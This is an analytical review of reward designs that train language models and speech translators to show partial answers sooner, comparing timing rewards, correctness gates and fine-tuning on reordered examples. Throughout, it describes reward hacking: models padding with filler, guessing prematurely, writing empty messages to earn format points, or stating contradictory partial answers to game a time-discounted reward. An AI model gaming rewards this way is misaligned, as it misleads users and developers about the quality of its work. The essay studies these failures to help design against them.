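
$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of output words that match a source word and $R$ is the number of matches divided by the number of source words. Filler lowers $P$. If six source words have six matching translations, $F$ is 1. Adding six empty words cuts $P$ to one half and $F$ to two thirds, which costs about 6.7 points. Liu and colleagues did not train for speed, but their check would make padding expensive wherever it appeared in the output.

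### Doubts about the improvement

Ouyang and colleagues were not sure that all of their model's improvement was real. BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference, fell from 44.5 before RL to 43.4 after it. MetricX and COMET are both neural networks, so a model trained to score well on one might also score well on the other without translating better. They therefore used Google's Gemini to score the Chinese translations, and concluded that the scores supported the concern about reward hacking.

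The researchers also compared 100 outputs by hand. In 28, the trained model had waited for more context and wrote more smoothly, and in another 10 it was more accurate. In six it had left something out, probably because MetricX favours fluent text over complete text. For example, one speaker warned that parts of a predicted program might contain errors "as they are grayed out", and the translation kept the warning but dropped the reason. Leaving out small details is a different fault from filler, but the lag measure would not penalise it.

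Tan, Ouchi and Sakti (2026), whose own method also produced low BLEU scores, offer a more favourable explanation for them in *SimPOTrans*. A good live translation often follows the order of the source, while the reference may rearrange it. In one of their examples, training lowered the BLEU score from 54.2 to 30.8, although the new version kept the core meaning and needed less reordering. This could explain some of the drop that Ouyang and colleagues saw, but not the result from Gemini, which does not depend on counting shared word sequences.

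### Scoring partial translations

A reward can also encourage speed without measuring time directly. Labiausse, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation Without Aligned Data*, trained a speech translator called Hibiki-Zero by checking how much it had translated correctly at regular points. After every eight words of the source, the reward is

$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{BLEU}(\hat{y}_t, y_t) + \alpha\,\mathrm{BLEU}(\hat{y}_T, y_T)$$

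Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the translation written up to time $t$, and $y_t$ is the reference translation of every sentence the speaker has started by then. The second term scores the finished translation. A model that has written nothing gets no reward at the early checks, which encourages prompt translation, but only words that match the reference count toward the reward.

A model can still use filler to exploit BLEU's penalty on short outputs. Suppose the reference has ten words and the model has written the first five correctly. The standard formula gives a score of about 37 out of 100. Adding two filler words raises it to 40 because the output is longer. But the model cannot remove the filler later, and once it has written all ten correct words, the filler in the middle cuts the final score from 100 to about 63. A single early check might therefore reward filler, but later checks and the final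 term make it a bad choice overall.

The reward also gives the model some incentive to guess how a sentence will end. Because $y_t$ includes the whole sentence in progress, a correct guess earns credit before the speaker finishes, but a wrong guess lowers every later score.

Higher values of the weight $\alpha$ gave better translations but longer lags, and Labiausse and colleagues chose 0.4. In a test with Italian, RL cut the length-adaptive lag from 4.5 seconds to 3.5 and raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.1. BLEU was also the training reward, so the rise is weak evidence of better quality, but it shows that the model did not become faster by padding its text.

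On short French clips, Hibiki-Zero scored 2.6 points higher than its predecessor, Hibiki, on BLEU but 1.2 points lower on COMET, an independent measure. On longer recordings, it scored higher on both.

Labiausse and colleagues found that RL could not teach the model to start translating early if it had never done so. When they started from a model trained to wait for each sentence to end, RL cut its lag only to around six seconds, far longer than in their main experiment. A chatbot that sometimes writes greetings but never partial answers would have the same problem, because RL could reinforce only the greetings.

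This design needs a reference for each stage of the translation, which sentence-by-sentence translations provide. The exact-match rewards of Xie and colleagues similarly needed known intermediate answers.

### Leaving speed out of the reward

Tan and colleagues do not reward speed at all. They first train a model to translate complete recordings, and then give it speech in two-second pieces and ask for a translation after each. The reward in this second stage is

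$$R = Q - 0.2\,M - 0.05\,P$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the whole translation, $M$ is a penalty for departing too far from the order of the source and $P$ is a penalty for repeating the previous piece. After training, a user can choose between speed and quality by changing the length of the pieces.

This reward gives extra words no credit for appearing early. Even so, Tan and colleagues found that the most common error during this training was the model repeating what it had just written, so they added $P$. A model that has to respond to every piece of speech may produce redundant text even without a reward for speed.

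On a set of scientific talks, the model's average lag was 1.6 seconds for German and 1.7 for Chinese, even though the reward contains no penalty for waiting. The model could have written nothing until the last piece and then translated everything.

Tan and colleagues also retrained Ouyang and colleagues' gated model with the same data and underlying language model as their own system, SimPOTrans. SimPOTrans scored better on COMET and MetricX across a range of lags, but worse on BLEU. MetricX is the fairer test because SimPOTrans was trained on a version of COMET. In this comparison, dropping the speed reward did not worsen the balance between speed and quality.

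The method may be harder to apply to chatbots. A live translator receives its source gradually, so a translation that follows the source can come out early without any reward for speed. A chatbot usually has the whole request before it starts, and a reward for quality alone doesn't encourage it to show part of an answer before it finishes reasoning. This may be why the silences grew longer in the RL runs of Wei and colleagues.

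## Rewarding early answers only when the final answer is right

A developer who wants a chatbot to show partial answers sooner may have to reward them. But showing text early is easier than getting the answer right. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that when one of two rewards is much easier to earn, a model often maximises that one whatever weight the developer gives it. They recommend gating the easier reward, so that it counts only when the harder one reaches a threshold $t$:

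$$\tilde{r}_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In live translation, the hard reward was a sentence's quality score. For a question with a known answer, it can be whether the final answer is right.

Liu and colleagues tested this with a limit on length, which resembles a timing reward because a model can meet it without reasoning well. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with one point for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often responses ran over the limit. Gating it had a much larger effect, as the results on the AIME mathematics competition show:

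| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO, their own variant of GRPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them up. With ordinary GRPO, the gate raised accuracy only on AIME. On four other mathematics tests, accuracy stayed the same or fell by about a point, and more responses ran over the limit. A gate can therefore remove much of the gain in speed without making the model more accurate.

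### Paying for correct partial answers

Xie and colleagues gate a reward for partial answers. Before weighting, a valid format earns their model 1 point and an invalid one costs 1. A right final answer earns 2 and a wrong one costs 1.5. Correct partial answers can add up to 0.5, according to

$$r_{\text{intermediate}} = \mathbb{1}(C) \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \mathrm{Correct}\big(y^{(k)}\big)$$

where $y^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th visible answer and $y^{(N)}$ the final one. The term $\mathbb{1}(C)$ is 1 if three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise:

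$$C = \text{valid format} \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Correct}\big(y^{(N)}\big) \,\wedge\, \big(\mathrm{Acc}(B) > \mathrm{Acc}(B-1) - \epsilon\big)$$

The last condition compares accuracy on the current training batch $B$ with accuracy on the previous batch. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, a drop of five percentage points or more switches the reward off for the whole batch. A batch has only 16 prompts, so drops of that size probably happen often by chance.

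The sum is only the general form. Xie and colleagues tried three ways of turning correct partial answers into points. All-or-none pays the full 0.5 if every partial answer is right and nothing otherwise. Partial credit pays an equal share for each right one. The time-discounted scheme pays more for right answers that come earlier:

$$r_{\text{intermediate}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } S = g \\ \dfrac{0.5}{|g|} \displaystyle\sum_{g_j \in S} \dfrac{1}{k_j} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

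Here $g$ is the set of known partial answers, $S$ is the set of those the model states, and $k_j$ is the number of the visible passage in which answer $j$ first appears. For the phone plans, the known partial answers would be £348 and £360. A model that states both in its first passage earns 0.5. If it states only £348, it earns 0.25 in the first passage or 0.125 in the second. The discount depends on the passage number, not the token count, so a long silence before the first passage does not reduce the reward.

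The results for their 1.5-billion-parameter model are averages over five tests, with TTFT as a share of the response:

| Training | Accuracy | TTFT |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, then answer | 0.420 | 0.875 |
| Interleaved, no reward for partial answers | 0.416 | 0.172 |
| Interleaved, ungated reward | 0.392 | 0.159 |
| Interleaved, gated, partial credit | 0.478 | 0.172 |
| Interleaved, gated, all-or-none | 0.489 | 0.162 |
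| Interleaved, gated, time-discounted | 0.501 | 0.169 |

Nearly all of the fall in TTFT came from the interleaved format, before any reward for partial answers was added. Adding the ungated reward then lowered TTFT slightly on all five tests, but accuracy fell on four of them. The five tests have only about 1,100 questions in total, so the average accuracy drop of 2.4 points could be due to chance.

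The time-discounted reward's gain of 8.5 points is too large to dismiss in that way, but it is uneven. Accuracy rose by about 18 points on both logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions, and by one to three points on the other three tests. Xie and colleagues also reported results from whichever checkpoint had the highest test score, which inflates the score of every method in the table. Gains of 4.5 and 5.8 points with two other RL algorithms, one of them GRPO, make the result more credible.

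Xie and colleagues blame the ungated reward's poor result on credit assignment, the difficulty of working out which part of a response earned the reward. They did not measure filler, so the comparison cannot show whether the ungated model wrote more of it.

The partial answers seem to help the model as well as the user. Rewarding them raised accuracy on four of the tests by 10.3 points when the model interleaved them with its reasoning, but by only 1.4 points in a further experiment where the model held them back until it had finished reasoning. The difference may arise because an answer stated early becomes part of the input for later reasoning.

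Only the training questions need known partial answers, and three of the five tests covered subjects absent from training.

### Hard gates, soft gates and no gate

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, describes training a small model to answer questions with a search engine. The reward added points for right answers to points for good behaviour, such as citing evidence and avoiding needless searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly right answers fell from about 27% to 20% while the training score kept rising. Verma then multiplied the behaviour points by

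$$g(F) = \frac{F}{1+e^{-F}}$$

where $F$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's answer overlaps with the right one. This is a soft gate. A wrong answer gets none of the behaviour points, a half-right one gets 31% of them and a fully right one gets 73%. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. In a later comparison, a model trained without the gate did not collapse but still did worse. These appear to be single runs, and Verma acknowledges that some of the book's results for this model conflict.

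Verma prefers a soft gate because a hard one gives no credit to an answer that is nearly right. *H²R* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, found that a hard gate worked better. Accuracy was 45.65% with a hard gate, 41.30% with a soft gate and 39.13% with none. Among wrong responses, the share whose reasoning scored highly was 0%, 18.7% and 34.2%, respectively. The accuracy figures match 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, so the hard gate may have led by only two or three questions.

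If the model is almost never right, it will almost never earn the reward for early answers under either kind of gate. In that case, Verma suggests training on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

Developers can also withdraw the extra reward partway through training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents that received an ungated reward for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage. After 30 updates this reward was still rising, but the reward for the finished edit had begun to fall. The agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. The system cut off 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the result counted. With the extra reward faded out between updates 20 and 30, the agents did as well as those trained on the result alone on three kinds of task and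 better on a fourth. Xie and colleagues' gated reward also faded, but without a schedule, because its conditions held less and less often as training went on.

Some rewards that ignore correctness do no obvious harm. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model that earned 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not its answer was right. On grade-school mathematics, the model wrote about six lines on average. Its right answers had more lines than its wrong ones, and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic. Simple padding would not produce that pattern. But a model that already writes three lines gains nothing by padding, while a model that would otherwise stay silent can improve its timing score by writing a greeting.

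### Speech models with several rewards

*Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* describes a model that receives speech in half-second steps. At each step it either waits or writes a short thought that it can read later. When the user stops talking, it writes one last thought and then answers, so training can shorten the user's wait only by shortening that last thought. The reward has six terms:

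| Term | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, $R_a$ | A right final answer | 1 |
| Format, $R_f$ | Answering only after the user has finished | 1 |
| Latency, $R_s$ | A short last thought | 1 |
| Update timing, $R_u$ | Thoughts that come soon after relevant information | 3 |
| Thought quality, $R_t$ | Short, concrete thoughts that support the answer | 1 |
| Consistency, $R_c$ | A chain of thoughts that supports the answer | 0.45 |

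For a response in the right format, these combine as

$$R = R_a + R_f + R_s + 3R_u + R_t + 0.45\,\mathbb{1}[R_a > 0]\,R_a R_c$$

The reward has two conditions. A response in the wrong format gets only its format score, even if the answer is right. The last term gives credit for consistency only when the answer is right.

Neither gate makes the reward for speed depend on correctness. The penalty is 0.3 points for each token after the first six in the last thought, up to a maximum of 3 points, so a six-token thought avoids it whether the answer is right or wrong. A small extra bonus for a brief last thought does require a right answer. To discourage empty thoughts, the model gets less credit for a right answer if it wrote implausibly little reasoning.

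The researchers trained versions with four, five and six terms, and tested them on about 9,000 questions in synthetic speech and on 186 recordings of people:

| Version | Accuracy, synthetic | Last thought (tokens) | Accuracy, human | Last thought (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.6% | 10.44 | 64.0% | 6.52 |
| SFT | 66.1% | 9.82 | 68.8% | 6.64 |
| RL, first four terms | 68.5% | 10.87 | 65.6% | 7.74 |
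| RL, with thought quality | 69.2% | 10.94 | 67.7% | 7.39 |
| RL, with quality and consistency | 70.3% | 8.99 | 65.1% | 6.33 |

All three RL versions had the latency term, but only the one with all six terms wrote a shorter last thought than the original model. On synthetic speech it saved about 1.5 tokens, or 15 milliseconds at 100 tokens a second, which no user would notice. Still, the result suggests that rewarding content need not make a model slower. The researchers also warn about optimising latency alone, but they report no version trained that way, so these results don't test that warning.

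The human recordings are a harder test of premature commitment, because each question has a plausible early answer that a later detail overturns. The six-term version got 121 of the 186 right, compared with 119 for the original model and 128 after SFT. With so few recordings, the differences could easily be due to chance.

InterRS, the Huawei speech model in *Thinking-while-speaking* (a separate system from ConvFill), alternates hidden reasoning with speech and reasons further while each spoken passage plays. Its timing reward scores each stretch of reasoning by its length in words, $L_i$:

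$$r_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left(\frac{L_i - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}/2}\right)^2\right)$$

With a target of 20 words, a 20-word stretch scores 1, a 15-word stretch scores 0.75 and a stretch of 10 words or fewer scores 0. The model therefore cannot raise its score by leaving its reasoning empty. The reward applies whether or not the answer is right. In a test on spoken mathematics, it cut total reasoning length by 18% without changing accuracy.

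InterRS also has a gated reward, which gives extra credit for fluent speech only when the answer is right. It measures fluency by how probable the spoken text is according to a reference model. Neither reward depends on whether a spoken passage contains any information, and stock phrases may score well for fluency because they are predictable. The paper's illustration of the method opens with "OK, Let's see..." To measure speed, the researchers recorded only whether each model could respond instantly, so their results don't establish whether training made such openers more common.

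### What a gate leaves open

A correctness gate has no effect on prompts that the model always gets right. Suppose GRPO compares four responses, any early text earns a bonus of 0.1, and some responses open with filler while the others have no text before the answer. The next table shows how much higher the advantage is for a response with filler than for an equally correct one without it.

| Group | No gate | Correctness gate |
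|---|---|---|
| Four wrong, one with filler | 2.31 | 0 |
| Two right and two wrong, one of each with filler | 0.20 | 0.19 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Four right, one with filler | 2.31 | 2.31 |

The gate removes the reward for filler before wrong answers but barely changes it before right ones. As a model improves, more of its groups resemble the last row. With 16 responses to each prompt, a model that is right 95% of the time gets all 16 right in 44% of groups, and one that is right 99% of the time does so in 85%.

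*StructReward* (2026), a method for models that reason about images, gives a second reward only when the final answer is right, so that this reward can rank the right answers. A right answer earns 0.25, and matching a reference solution's steps can add up to 0.86. If a developer replaced the step matching with a timing score, a right answer with filler could earn several times as much as one without it.

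A gate discourages guessing more than filler, but it does not remove the incentive to guess. Suppose again that a model is right 60% of the time when it guesses and 95% of the time after full reasoning, and that early text earns a bonus $b$. Without a gate, guessing beats silent reasoning at any bonus above 0.35. With a gate, it does so only when

$$0.60(1+b) > 0.95$$

so the bonus has to exceed 0.58. Filler followed by full reasoning earns the bonus 95% of the time even with the gate, so the gate takes away only a twentieth of what filler would otherwise earn.

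*AdaptR1* (2026) gives a model a bonus for skipping reasoning if its answer is good enough. The model answers questions in several steps and can choose at each one not to reason. The bonus is capped and gives a weight of 0.9 to the first step and 0.1 to all later ones. This could save time on easy questions, but a lucky guess that passes the threshold also earns the bonus.

Filler such as "Let me look into that" earns nothing under the reward that Xie and colleagues designed, because each partial answer has to match a known one, not because the final answer has to be right. Filler also doesn't lower the reward if the model goes on to show every known partial answer, since the time-discounted scheme then gives the full 0.5 whatever came first.

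Even this check accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning. In one example that Xie and colleagues present as a success, the model solves a puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Its hidden reasoning contradicts itself by describing Sebastian as "a knight (since he always lies)", yet all five of its partial answers and its final answer are right. Each partial answer had only two possible values, so luck could have played a large part. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards for final answers encourage models to guess and then verify, because the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by searching.

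The time-discounted formula can also be gamed because it counts every known correct answer the model states at least once and ignores the wrong ones. A model could write "Mia is a knight" in one passage and "Mia is a knave" in another, and still receive the full reward if its final answer was right. Xie and colleagues do not report this behaviour, but their models listed several possibilities within one passage when an earlier rule allowed it. Deducting points for each wrong partial answer would remove the incentive.

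If a request has no known partial answers, a developer would have to check whether the reasoning so far supports the early text, as Wei and colleagues do when they build training examples.

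## Teaching early answers by example, without paying for speed

Developers can also check early text before training begins, so that they don't have to score it through the reward. Wei and colleagues do this in their method, Side-by-Side Interleaved Reasoning. They start with correct responses, move each part of the answer to the earliest point where the reasoning supports it, and fine-tune a model on the result. RL then makes the model's final answers more accurate.

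The objective they state in the paper includes speed. It adds a penalty for latency to the loss for doing the task badly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lat}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of latency. But the reward in their main RL runs has no latency penalty. It depends only on whether the final answer is right, so showing text early earns the model nothing, whether the text is filler or a useful partial answer.

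### Moving each part of the answer

To make a training example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasons about a question and writes a response. Wei and colleagues discard the responses with wrong final answers. A program then splits the reasoning and the response into blocks at each blank line.

Next, GPT-OSS-120B acts as a checker. It reads the first $k$ blocks of reasoning and counts how many blocks of the response they support, starting at the top of the response and stopping at the first block that lacks support. If $c_k$ is this count, the number of response blocks that can appear by that point is

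$$\ell_k = \max(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_k)$$

Taking the maximum helps when the checker marks a block as supported but fails to do so again when given more reasoning. Newly supported blocks go directly after reasoning block $k$. If there are none, the hidden reasoning continues.

The checker's instructions count a response block as supported only if it contains no new calculation, no new inference and no claim that combines facts the reasoning has not yet combined. The block may paraphrase the reasoning, change its notation or rely on common background knowledge. If the checker is unsure, it has to hold the block back.

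Suppose the reasoning about the phone-plan question has four blocks and the response has three: "Plan A comes to £348", "Plan B comes to £360" and "Plan A is cheaper by £12".

| Reasoning block | Response blocks supported | Text released |
|---|---|---|
| Two years is 24 months, and only plan A has a joining fee. | 0 | None |
| Plan A: 24 × 12 = 288, and 288 + 60 = 348. | 1 | "Plan A comes to £348." |
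| Plan B: 24 × 15 = 360. | 2 | "Plan B comes to £360." |
| 360 − 348 = 12, so plan A is cheaper. | 3 | "Plan A is cheaper by £12." |

After the third block, a reader could work out the difference between the totals, but the checker still holds back the last line because the subtraction would be a new calculation. Because the response gives plan A first, plan B's total would have to wait for plan A's even if the reasoning worked out plan B first.

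### What the check can miss

This check guards against premature commitment better than against filler. It tests whether the reasoning supports a block, not whether the block is useful, and an empty sentence needs hardly any support. If a response opened with "Let's compare the two plans", the checker could approve that line after the first block of reasoning, and the model would learn to open with it. GPT-OSS-120B was not rewarded for early text when it wrote these responses, so they may contain little filler, but Wei and colleagues do not report how much.

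They also give no figure for the checker's accuracy, and say only that it can occasionally release text too early or too late. Taking the maximum makes early releases harder to undo, because one wrong approval stands whatever the later checks find. Suppose the checker wrongly approves a block in 1% of checks and its errors are independent. If it makes 100 checks before the reasoning really supports the block, the chance that it releases the block too early is

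$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

In practice, the errors would probably cluster on the same difficult examples, which would lower this figure. But some of the reasoning is hundreds of blocks long, so even a small error rate could matter.

Because the training examples start from correct responses, a trained model may also show users its early mistakes. Suppose the reasoning in an example first puts plan A at £288, leaving out the joining fee, and corrects this to £348 ten blocks later. The finished response says £348, so the example shows the user nothing when the wrong figure appears. A trained model that makes the same slip has no finished response to check against, and other examples have taught it to state a total as soon as it has one, so it may show the user £288. Examples in which a model corrects something it has already shown might help, but this method is unlikely to produce many.

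### Accuracy and waiting after training

The next table gives results for the smaller of the two models, Qwen3-4B, on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

| Version | Accuracy | Inter-update wait (tokens) | Mean position of visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.3% | 17,339 | 17,862 |
| Conventional, after SFT | 62.9% | 20,542 | 20,807 |
| Conventional, end of RL | 73.8% | 21,316 | 21,580 |
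| Interleaved, after SFT | 38.3% | 4,035 | 8,002 |
| Interleaved, partway through RL | 69.4% | 6,641 | 14,744 |
| Interleaved, end of RL | 80.0% | 8,519 | 17,981 |

The least accurate version in the table has the shortest wait, so a developer who chose by wait alone would pick it. Wei and colleagues attribute the low accuracy after SFT to the new format, which breaks up reasoning that the model used to write in one stretch. RL more than made up for the loss. At 100 tokens a second, the final interleaved model's average wait would be about 85 seconds, compared with 213 for the conventional one.

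The gain in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in waiting time. This competition has 30 problems, so a lead of 6.2 points amounts to about two problems, although the scores are averaged over 16 attempts at each. The interleaved model also had 600 steps of RL, compared with 480 for the conventional model. With the larger model, accuracy was nearly tied, and interleaving shortened the wait by only 17%.

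On other subjects, the comparison depends on the baseline. Each cell below gives the smaller model's accuracy and then its inter-update wait in tokens.

| Test | Original model | Conventional, end of RL | Interleaved, end of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.9%, 8,108 | 19.0%, 16,338 | 49.3%, 7,738 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 66.9%, 8,665 | 39.3%, 12,579 | 39.6%, 9,631 |
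| Unfamiliar rules (KOR-Bench) | 52.6%, 1,182 | 19.5%, 1,681 | 33.0%, 1,321 |

Interleaved reasoning beats conventional reasoning on both accuracy and waiting time in every row, though only just on coding accuracy. But the original model, before this training, was more accurate than either, and on coding and unfamiliar rules it also had shorter waits than the interleaved model. A developer whose users mostly ask about code would therefore have done better to keep the original model. Training on mathematics seems to have made both versions worse at other subjects.

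### What RL does to the updates

A reward that depends only on the final answer does not encourage the model to keep its updates. Wei and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, which could have held the model closer to its fine-tuned version. In a separate experiment with the smaller model, the average number of hidden stretches in a response fell from 6.0 to 3.7 over the first 400 steps of RL, a partial return to reasoning in one stretch.

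The researchers also tested an optional incentive for shorter silences. It gives each response a structure score $S_i$, which is higher when the response's longest hidden stretch is shorter. Wrong responses all get the score for the longest stretch in the batch. The incentive then sets the rewards $R_i$ as close as possible to these scores while keeping right and wrong responses apart:

$$\min_{R} \sum_i (R_i - S_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} R_i \ge \bar{R} + 0.5 & \text{if response } i \text{ is right} \\ R_i \le \bar{R} - 0.5 & \text{if response } i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

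Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. Suppose two of four responses are right. The longest silence in one is 2,000 tokens, and the longest in the other is 6,000 tokens, which is also the longest in the batch.

| Response | Structure score | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +1 | 0.67 | +1.35 |
| Right, 6,000 tokens | −1 | 0.00 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.33 | −0.96 |
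| Wrong | −1 | −1.33 | −0.96 |

The second right response has the same structure score as the wrong ones but still gets a positive advantage, which an ordinary timing penalty does not guarantee.

With the incentive, the average number of hidden stretches rose from 6.0 to 7.5. Accuracy improved more slowly than without it but eventually came close to the same level. Wei and colleagues do not say what the extra visible passages contained, so some may have been filler.

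### Looking for filler in the results

On mathematics, the smaller model's waits fell far more than the mean position of its visible tokens did. Either filler or short, useful updates can produce this pattern, so the case that the updates are useful depends on the entailment check, which tests whether the reasoning supports each block. But that check covered only the fine-tuning examples, and RL then changed the model's behaviour with no check on its visible text. Wei and colleagues report no filler rates for the trained models and leave the study of unsupported early text to future work.

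The amount of visible text offers some indirect evidence about filler, because a model that had added a lot of filler would show more text in total. On the coding and unfamiliar-rules tests, the interleaved models showed 27% to 84% more text than the conventional ones after SFT. By the end of RL, they showed between 14% less and 8% more, so RL seems to have removed most of the excess.

This makes heavy padding unlikely on those two tests, but short notes could still go unnoticed. Nine three-token notes would add only 27 tokens to the smaller model's average coding response of 207 visible tokens. On coding, that model's average wait was about 85% as long as its total reasoning, so it probably showed little before the end. The paper gives no comparable lengths for mathematics, where the waits fell most.

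A developer could test the trained model by running the same checker on its responses and counting the visible passages that the earlier reasoning supports. Filler could pass that test, so someone would also have to judge whether each passage was useful.

### Empty messages without a speed reward

Leaving speed out of the reward does not guarantee that a model will avoid filler. Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to talk to users while it calls tools. They used about 58,000 interleaved examples for SFT and then applied RL with a reward in three parts:

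- **Format** gives 1 point if the response has at least one well-formed message or tool call.
- **Tool use** gives 1 point for an exactly correct tool call and can take a point away for a wrong one.
- **Message quality** gives up to 1 point from a judge model, but only if the tool call is correct.

None of these parts measures speed, but Tong and colleagues found that the model still began writing redundant visible messages that "carry no meaningful content" to earn small format rewards. They prevented this with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choice of next token varied, so it keeps trying other ways of responding.

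They give no count or examples of these messages. Their formula also does not fully explain the behaviour, because it awards the format point only once, however many messages the model writes. An empty message may be an easy way to get that point when a tool call goes wrong.

Ordinary test scores might not reveal the problem. The model averaged 27.8 across five groups of tests without the entropy bonus and 29.6 with it. Tong and colleagues do not say whether the version that scored 27.8 wrote empty messages, but a developer would not know from a gap of that size to look for them.

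The training examples also encourage messages with little content. About three-quarters of the RL examples call for progress updates, which are meant to reduce "waiting anxiety", according to the annotation guidelines. In one example, the model writes that it is retrieving a company's financial statements and is on step 1 of 3. This is honest and may reassure the user, but it contains no finding. A model trained on such examples will learn to write status messages, whereas the examples that Wei and colleagues built should teach it to write parts of the answer.

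The scores and waiting times of these models again show the danger of choosing by speed:

| Version | Wait for first visible text (seconds) | Average tool-use score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reasoning | 0.05 | 22.2 |
| Interleaved, ordinary GRPO | 0.61 | 33.4 |
| Interleaved, ARC | 1.27 | 41.7 |
| Original model, reasoning first | 4.91 | 31.4 |

ARC, the method the paper proposes, compares each response only with others that follow the same strategy, such as giving updates or asking a question first. The model trained with ARC had twice the wait of the one trained with ordinary GRPO and scored higher. However, its average lead on tool use over three training runs was 2.8 points, much smaller than the 8.3 in the table.

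### Showing a plan first

Liang and colleagues, in research led from Google DeepMind, built PLANTAIN, a system whose first visible text is a plan for doing the task. This avoids having to decide when part of an answer is ready, because a plan can be useful before the model has worked out any results. The user can also object to the plan before the model spends time on the wrong approach.

Their training examples come from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which writes a stretch of reasoning, then a plan, then more reasoning and so on. To keep the reasoning short, they cut off each stretch after 256 tokens and prompt the model for the next visible part. A fixed limit therefore sets the timing in these examples, and they don't check that the reasoning supports what follows. They needed only 125 examples according to the main text, or 176 according to the appendix.

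RL then rewards the trained model for correct code and a helpful plan. In a response with the right format, a good plan earns full credit even if the code fails every test. Counting the plan only when the code is correct, as Xie and colleagues did, would prevent this.

On average across four tests, the wait for the first visible text fell by 64% with Qwen3-4B and by 66% with Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose as well, but by an amount that depends on how many tokens the models could use:

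| Model | Token limit | Reasons, then answers | Plans first | Plans first, judge can reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4,096 | 56.9% | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8,192 | 59.8% | 60.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 59.0% | 61.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,192 | 63.5% | 64.5% | 65.4% |

The paper's headline gain of about 6% most closely matches Qwen3-8B's 5.8-point gain with the smaller token limit and a judge that could reject plans. With the larger limit, the gain shrinks to 1.9 points. At the smaller limit, many of the conventional responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so part of the gain there came from finishing in time.

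The comparison also favours the plan-first models because only they had extra training. Some of that training used problems from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the evaluation appears to have covered all 500, so those models had probably seen some of the test problems. The training did not use two of the tests, on database queries and on reading long texts. With the larger token limit, planning first raised accuracy by 1.3 and 1.5 points on the database test and made almost no difference on the reading test. These results suggest that plans can come early without reducing accuracy, but they are weak evidence that plans improve it.

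One of the paper's examples shows how a plan can look sensible but be wrong. The user asks which customer in a category called LAM had the lowest consumption in 2012. The model plans to link a table of monthly consumption to a table of petrol stations by station number, but the consumption table has no station numbers. The final query makes the same mistake, so it would not run. A user who knew the database could have stopped the model after reading the plan, but the plan might have reassured a user who didn't.

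Liang and colleagues did not test whether people catch such mistakes. They used a judge model in place of the user and told it to consider whether each plan was complete, feasible, clear and in line with the request. They leave studies with people to future work.

### How people use plans

A Microsoft study provides some of this missing evidence, although for a different system. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to each do two similar spreadsheet tasks, one with an AI agent that started work at once and one with an agent that planned first. The planning agent could ask clarifying questions, and then showed a plan of up to seven steps, which participants could edit or run only in part.

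Participants preferred the planning agent on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration, but the finished spreadsheets were similar, and participants were about equally satisfied with them. Tasks took longer with the planning agent (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8), although participants spent fewer turns correcting the result. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan.

The preference is hard to interpret because the researchers demonstrated the planning agent's interface before participants used it, but not the simpler agent's. Users could also see both agents' reasoning, so the study did not compare showing an early plan with showing nothing. It does suggest that a judge's approval of a plan, or even a user's, is weak evidence that the result will be better.

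Most of the useful exchange happened before the plan appeared. Participants answered 88 of the planning agent's 99 clarifying questions, and those answers supplied 44% of the requirements they gave it. Only about 8% of the requirements came in response to the plan. When a request is ambiguous, the most helpful early message may therefore be a question, which would get no credit under a measure of how soon part of an answer appears.

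## Limiting how far the timing score is pushed

A developer who keeps a timing score in the reward can still limit how strongly it shapes the model. The usual methods are general defences against reward hacking. Researchers have tested them mostly on other kinds of hacking, so their effect on filler must partly be calculated.

### What a KL penalty costs filler

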